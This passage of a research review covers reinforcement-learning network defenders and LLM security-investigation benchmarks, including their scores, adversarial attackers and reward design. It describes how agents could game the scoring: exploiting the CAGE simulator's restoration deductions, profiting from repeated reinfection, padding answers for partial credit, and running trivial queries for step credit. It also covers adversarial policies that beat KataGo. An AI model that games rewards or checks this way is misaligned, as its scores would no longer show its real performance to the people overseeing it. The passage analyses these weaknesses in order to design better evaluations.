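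CAGE 4 has a team of five defenders, each responsible for one or more zones of a network. Over 500 steps, they can examine computers, install decoys, block traffic, remove malware or restore a computer to a clean state. The team loses points when users cannot work or the attacker disrupts a critical service, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that its defender was the best learned entry but finished fifth, behind programs with hand-written rules.

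### Dividing a defender into sub-policies

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) gave each CAGE 4 defender separate sub-policies for investigating computers and for recovering them. The best version, H-MARL Expert, used a fixed rule to choose between the two. The recovery policy acted if a computer showed clear signs of an attack, such as a malicious file, and the investigation policy acted otherwise.

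This defender scored −130 on average, compared with −180 for a defender that learned a single policy. It also restored far fewer healthy computers by mistake, with 2.2 wasted recoveries per game compared with 28, though it made fewer useful recoveries too (6.1 compared with 10.5). A defender that had to learn the sub-policies and the choice between them at the same time scored −238, worse than the single policy.

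The result is good evidence that splitting up the actions can help a defender learn. But the sub-policies learned from the whole team's reward, and nobody approved their steps separately. Under the fixed rule, the recovery policy also acts only after investigation has found clear signs of an attack, so an attacker who left none might never trigger it, though Singh and colleagues did not test this directly.

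The rule for choosing between sub-policies became harder to write when the researchers added a third sub-policy, which blocks traffic. Blocking disrupts users, so they tried choosing it at random in a quarter of the cases without signs of an attack. Training then became unstable. A version that learned when to use each sub-policy did better.

### Attackers that the defenders had not met

Singh and colleagues report scores against four attackers, but they seem to have trained the defenders separately for each one. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Trident*. They took four trained CAGE 4 defenders, stopped their learning and trained a new attacker against each. A small language model planned the attack, another turned the plan into code, and the planner learned from how well the code performed. HMARL3 and HMARL4 in the table are hierarchical defenders, and HMARL3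 appears to be H-MARL Expert.

| Defender | Score, standard attacker | Score, new attacker | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 |
| Single policy | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −850 | 717 |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 |

All four defenders did much worse. The hierarchical defenders lost fewer points than the other two, so the result doesn't suggest that dividing the work made them easier to beat. But the attackers were trained with rewards for breaking into computers and disrupting services, and nobody directed them to target the boundaries between sub-policies.

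Blind spots in what the defenders had learned, which Masukawa and colleagues blame for the losses, may be only part of the explanation. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wrote an attacker by hand that gained control of computers faster and spent more of its time on the damage that counts most in the score. Against this attacker, H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136 to −843, almost exactly its score against Masukawa and colleagues' trained attacker, and the graph-based defender's score fell from −187 to −1,116. Some of these losses would probably occur with any defender, because the attacker is more destructive. To separate the two causes, researchers would need the score of a defender trained against the more destructive attacker from the beginning.

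The audit by Rice and colleagues also found that the score is a poor measure of protection. The simulator subtracts one point each time the defenders order a computer restored. These deductions account for 40 of the 51 points separating H-MARL Expert from the graph-based defender, so most of H-MARL Expert's lead comes from ordering fewer restorations.

A restoration takes several steps. If a defender is given another order while it is still busy, the simulator ignores the order but deducts points for it anyway. When Rice and colleagues switched off the part of H-MARL Expert that prevents such orders, it lost another 146 points, even though the simulator carried out the same actions. Training on this score therefore strongly rewards an AI for learning how the simulator deducts points for steps, whether or not that helps the network.

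### Simple and detailed rewards

Many simulators use dense rewards, which combine frequent penalties and bonuses for particular actions and network states. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared them with simpler rewards in two simulators, Yawning Titan (an abstract network) and MiniCAGE (a faster version of CAGE 2). The researchers trained each type of defender 25 times and counted the compromised computers at each step, a measure that does not depend on the reward used in training. The table gives the averages for Yawning Titan's largest network, which had 50 computers, and for MiniCAGE, which used closely equivalent rewards.

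| Reward at each step | Compromised, Yawning Titan | Compromised, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 9.8 | 1.29 |
| The same, and −1 if all are | 6.6 | 1.35 |
| −1 if all computers are compromised | 26.8 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each compromised computer | 17.8 | Not tested |
| Detailed penalties, including for actions | 16.1 | 1.41 |

The simple positive rewards did best. A defender could earn one at every step, although Bates and colleagues call them sparse. Because these rewards depend on the state of the whole network, they are closer to a whole-case check repeated at each step than to a single verdict at the end of a case. The reward given only when every computer was compromised did worst, partly because an improving defender receives it less and less often. Feedback only from major breaches would have the same weakness.

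The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, and some risks were greater. In the worst 5% of cases, defenders trained with the first reward left 3.11 computers compromised on average, compared with 2.02 for those trained with the detailed penalties. The attacker also disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per game instead of 0.03. Bates and colleagues call this a slight increase and point out that the attacker gained high-level control of far fewer computers outside the user zone. A company that depended on the critical server might still prefer the detailed penalties. The attackers followed fixed strategies in both simulators, so the study does not show how either kind of defender would cope with an attacker that adapts.

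Step rewards can also make failure profitable. If an AI earns a point each time it cleans an infected computer, it can earn ten points by letting an intruder infect the same computer ten times. Developers can avoid this by giving every state of the network a value, Φ, and rewarding only changes in it:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ at 1, the AI loses a point when the computer becomes infected and regains it when the computer is clean again, so it earns nothing from the cycle. Bates and colleagues note that rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best, but say it is unclear whether anyone can construct them when defenders see only part of the network.

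*Ask the Expert* (2026) uses step rewards without that guarantee. A language model advises on how to repair particular computers, and the researchers turn this advice into extra rewards during training. The trained defender runs without the language model, which avoids delays and keeps a component that could be manipulated out of the live system. This method is close to training on approval of single steps, except that the approval comes from an AI.

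### Partial credit for investigations

CAGE defenders choose from a short list of actions, whereas AI agents based on language models can search logs and write reports. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, test such agents on 589 questions about eight simulated attacks, with evidence in 57 tables of logs. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for intermediate findings, worth 0.4 for the one just before the solution and 0.4 times as much for each step further back. If an answer to a five-step question contains everything except the solution, it earns:

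0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 ≈ 0.65

An answer with only the earliest finding earns less than 0.03. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. This scheme usefully distinguishes an investigation that nearly succeeded from one that found nothing. But it checks whether the findings appear in the submitted answer, not whether the agent understood how they were connected. An agent trained on these scores might learn to list every account and address it came across.

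Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *CTI-REALM*, score a different job, in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. The total is a weighted sum of five scores between 0 and 1:

- finding the relevant report: 0.125
- naming the ATT&CK techniques: 0.075
- choosing the right sources of telemetry: 0.10
- running at least two successful queries: 0.05
- quality of the final rule: 0.65

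An agent could complete the first four steps perfectly, write a useless rule and still earn 0.35, just below the 0.36 that OpenAI's o4-mini scored. The step scores are also a poor guide to which models write the best rules. GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting earned the credit for queries in 22% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 92%, yet both scored 0.337 for their final rules. Counting queries was presumably easy to automate, but an AI trained to earn that credit could get it by running any two queries that worked.

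According to Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, a later post about the benchmark, step scores show where an agent struggles and where people need to review its work. The post reports a top score of 0.685, up from 0.637 in the original study. A language model grades some of the work, which could bias scores in favour of an agent running on the same model. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found no sign of this for GLM-5.3-flash, whose score was the same to two decimal places whether or not it was one of the judges.

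So far, researchers have used these two benchmarks mainly for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues offer their step scores as a training signal but report no training on them. Wu and colleagues describe only a preliminary attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o and leave reinforcement learning on step rewards to future work. *Minerva* (2026) trained language models with partial credit, for example when a model named the right general ATT&CK technique but the wrong variant. However, this credit was for part of a single answer, not for successive steps of an investigation.

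### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A system that performs extremely well on average can still have a weakness that an opponent can learn to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers trained against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attackers didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the same trick.

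*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions built to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, so the programs had not learned to counter that type of attack in general.

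These findings are a warning about AI defenders generally, not about process feedback in particular. KataGo learned mainly from the outcomes of whole games, which the rules of Go define exactly, so even exact outcome feedback doesn't guarantee robustness.

Network defence also differs from Go in ways that favour defenders. The Go attackers could practise for as long as they liked against an unchanging copy of the program. An intruder can sometimes buy the same security product and practise on it, but won't know how a particular company has configured it, and a failed attempt may alert the staff. A SOC can also combine an AI with decoys and with people, whose weaknesses differ from the AI's. Other differences favour intruders. They have far more possible moves than a Go player, and a defender can't see the whole network the way a Go program sees the whole board.

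Retraining may work better in network defence than it did in Go. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes attackers that learned to use new actions against trained defenders. Defenders retrained against those attackers did significantly better and remained effective against the original attackers. Given the Go results, a harder test would be to train new attackers against the retrained defenders.

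### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a network defender on separate approvals of its steps and then attacked the boundaries between those steps. Masukawa and colleagues came closest by training new attackers against hierarchical defenders. However, those defenders learned from their team's results, and the attackers had no particular reason to look for boundaries.

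CAGE 4 could support such an experiment. Researchers could train one hierarchical defender on approvals from checkers who see only one sub-policy's material, a second on approvals from checkers who see the whole case, and a third on the team's results. They could then train new attackers against each defender, giving some an extra reward for spreading an attack across sub-policies. If the attackers given the extra reward did far more damage to the first defender than to the other two, while ordinary attackers did about the same damage to all three, limiting each checker to one sub-policy would be the likely cause.

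The researchers would have to measure lost work and compromised computers instead of relying on the CAGE score, which penalizes restorations. They would also need many training runs, because when Rice and colleagues retrained the graph-based defender three times with the same procedure, its average scores ranged from −317 to −190. At least some of the checkers should be people, because a program that imitates a human checker may not make the same mistakes.
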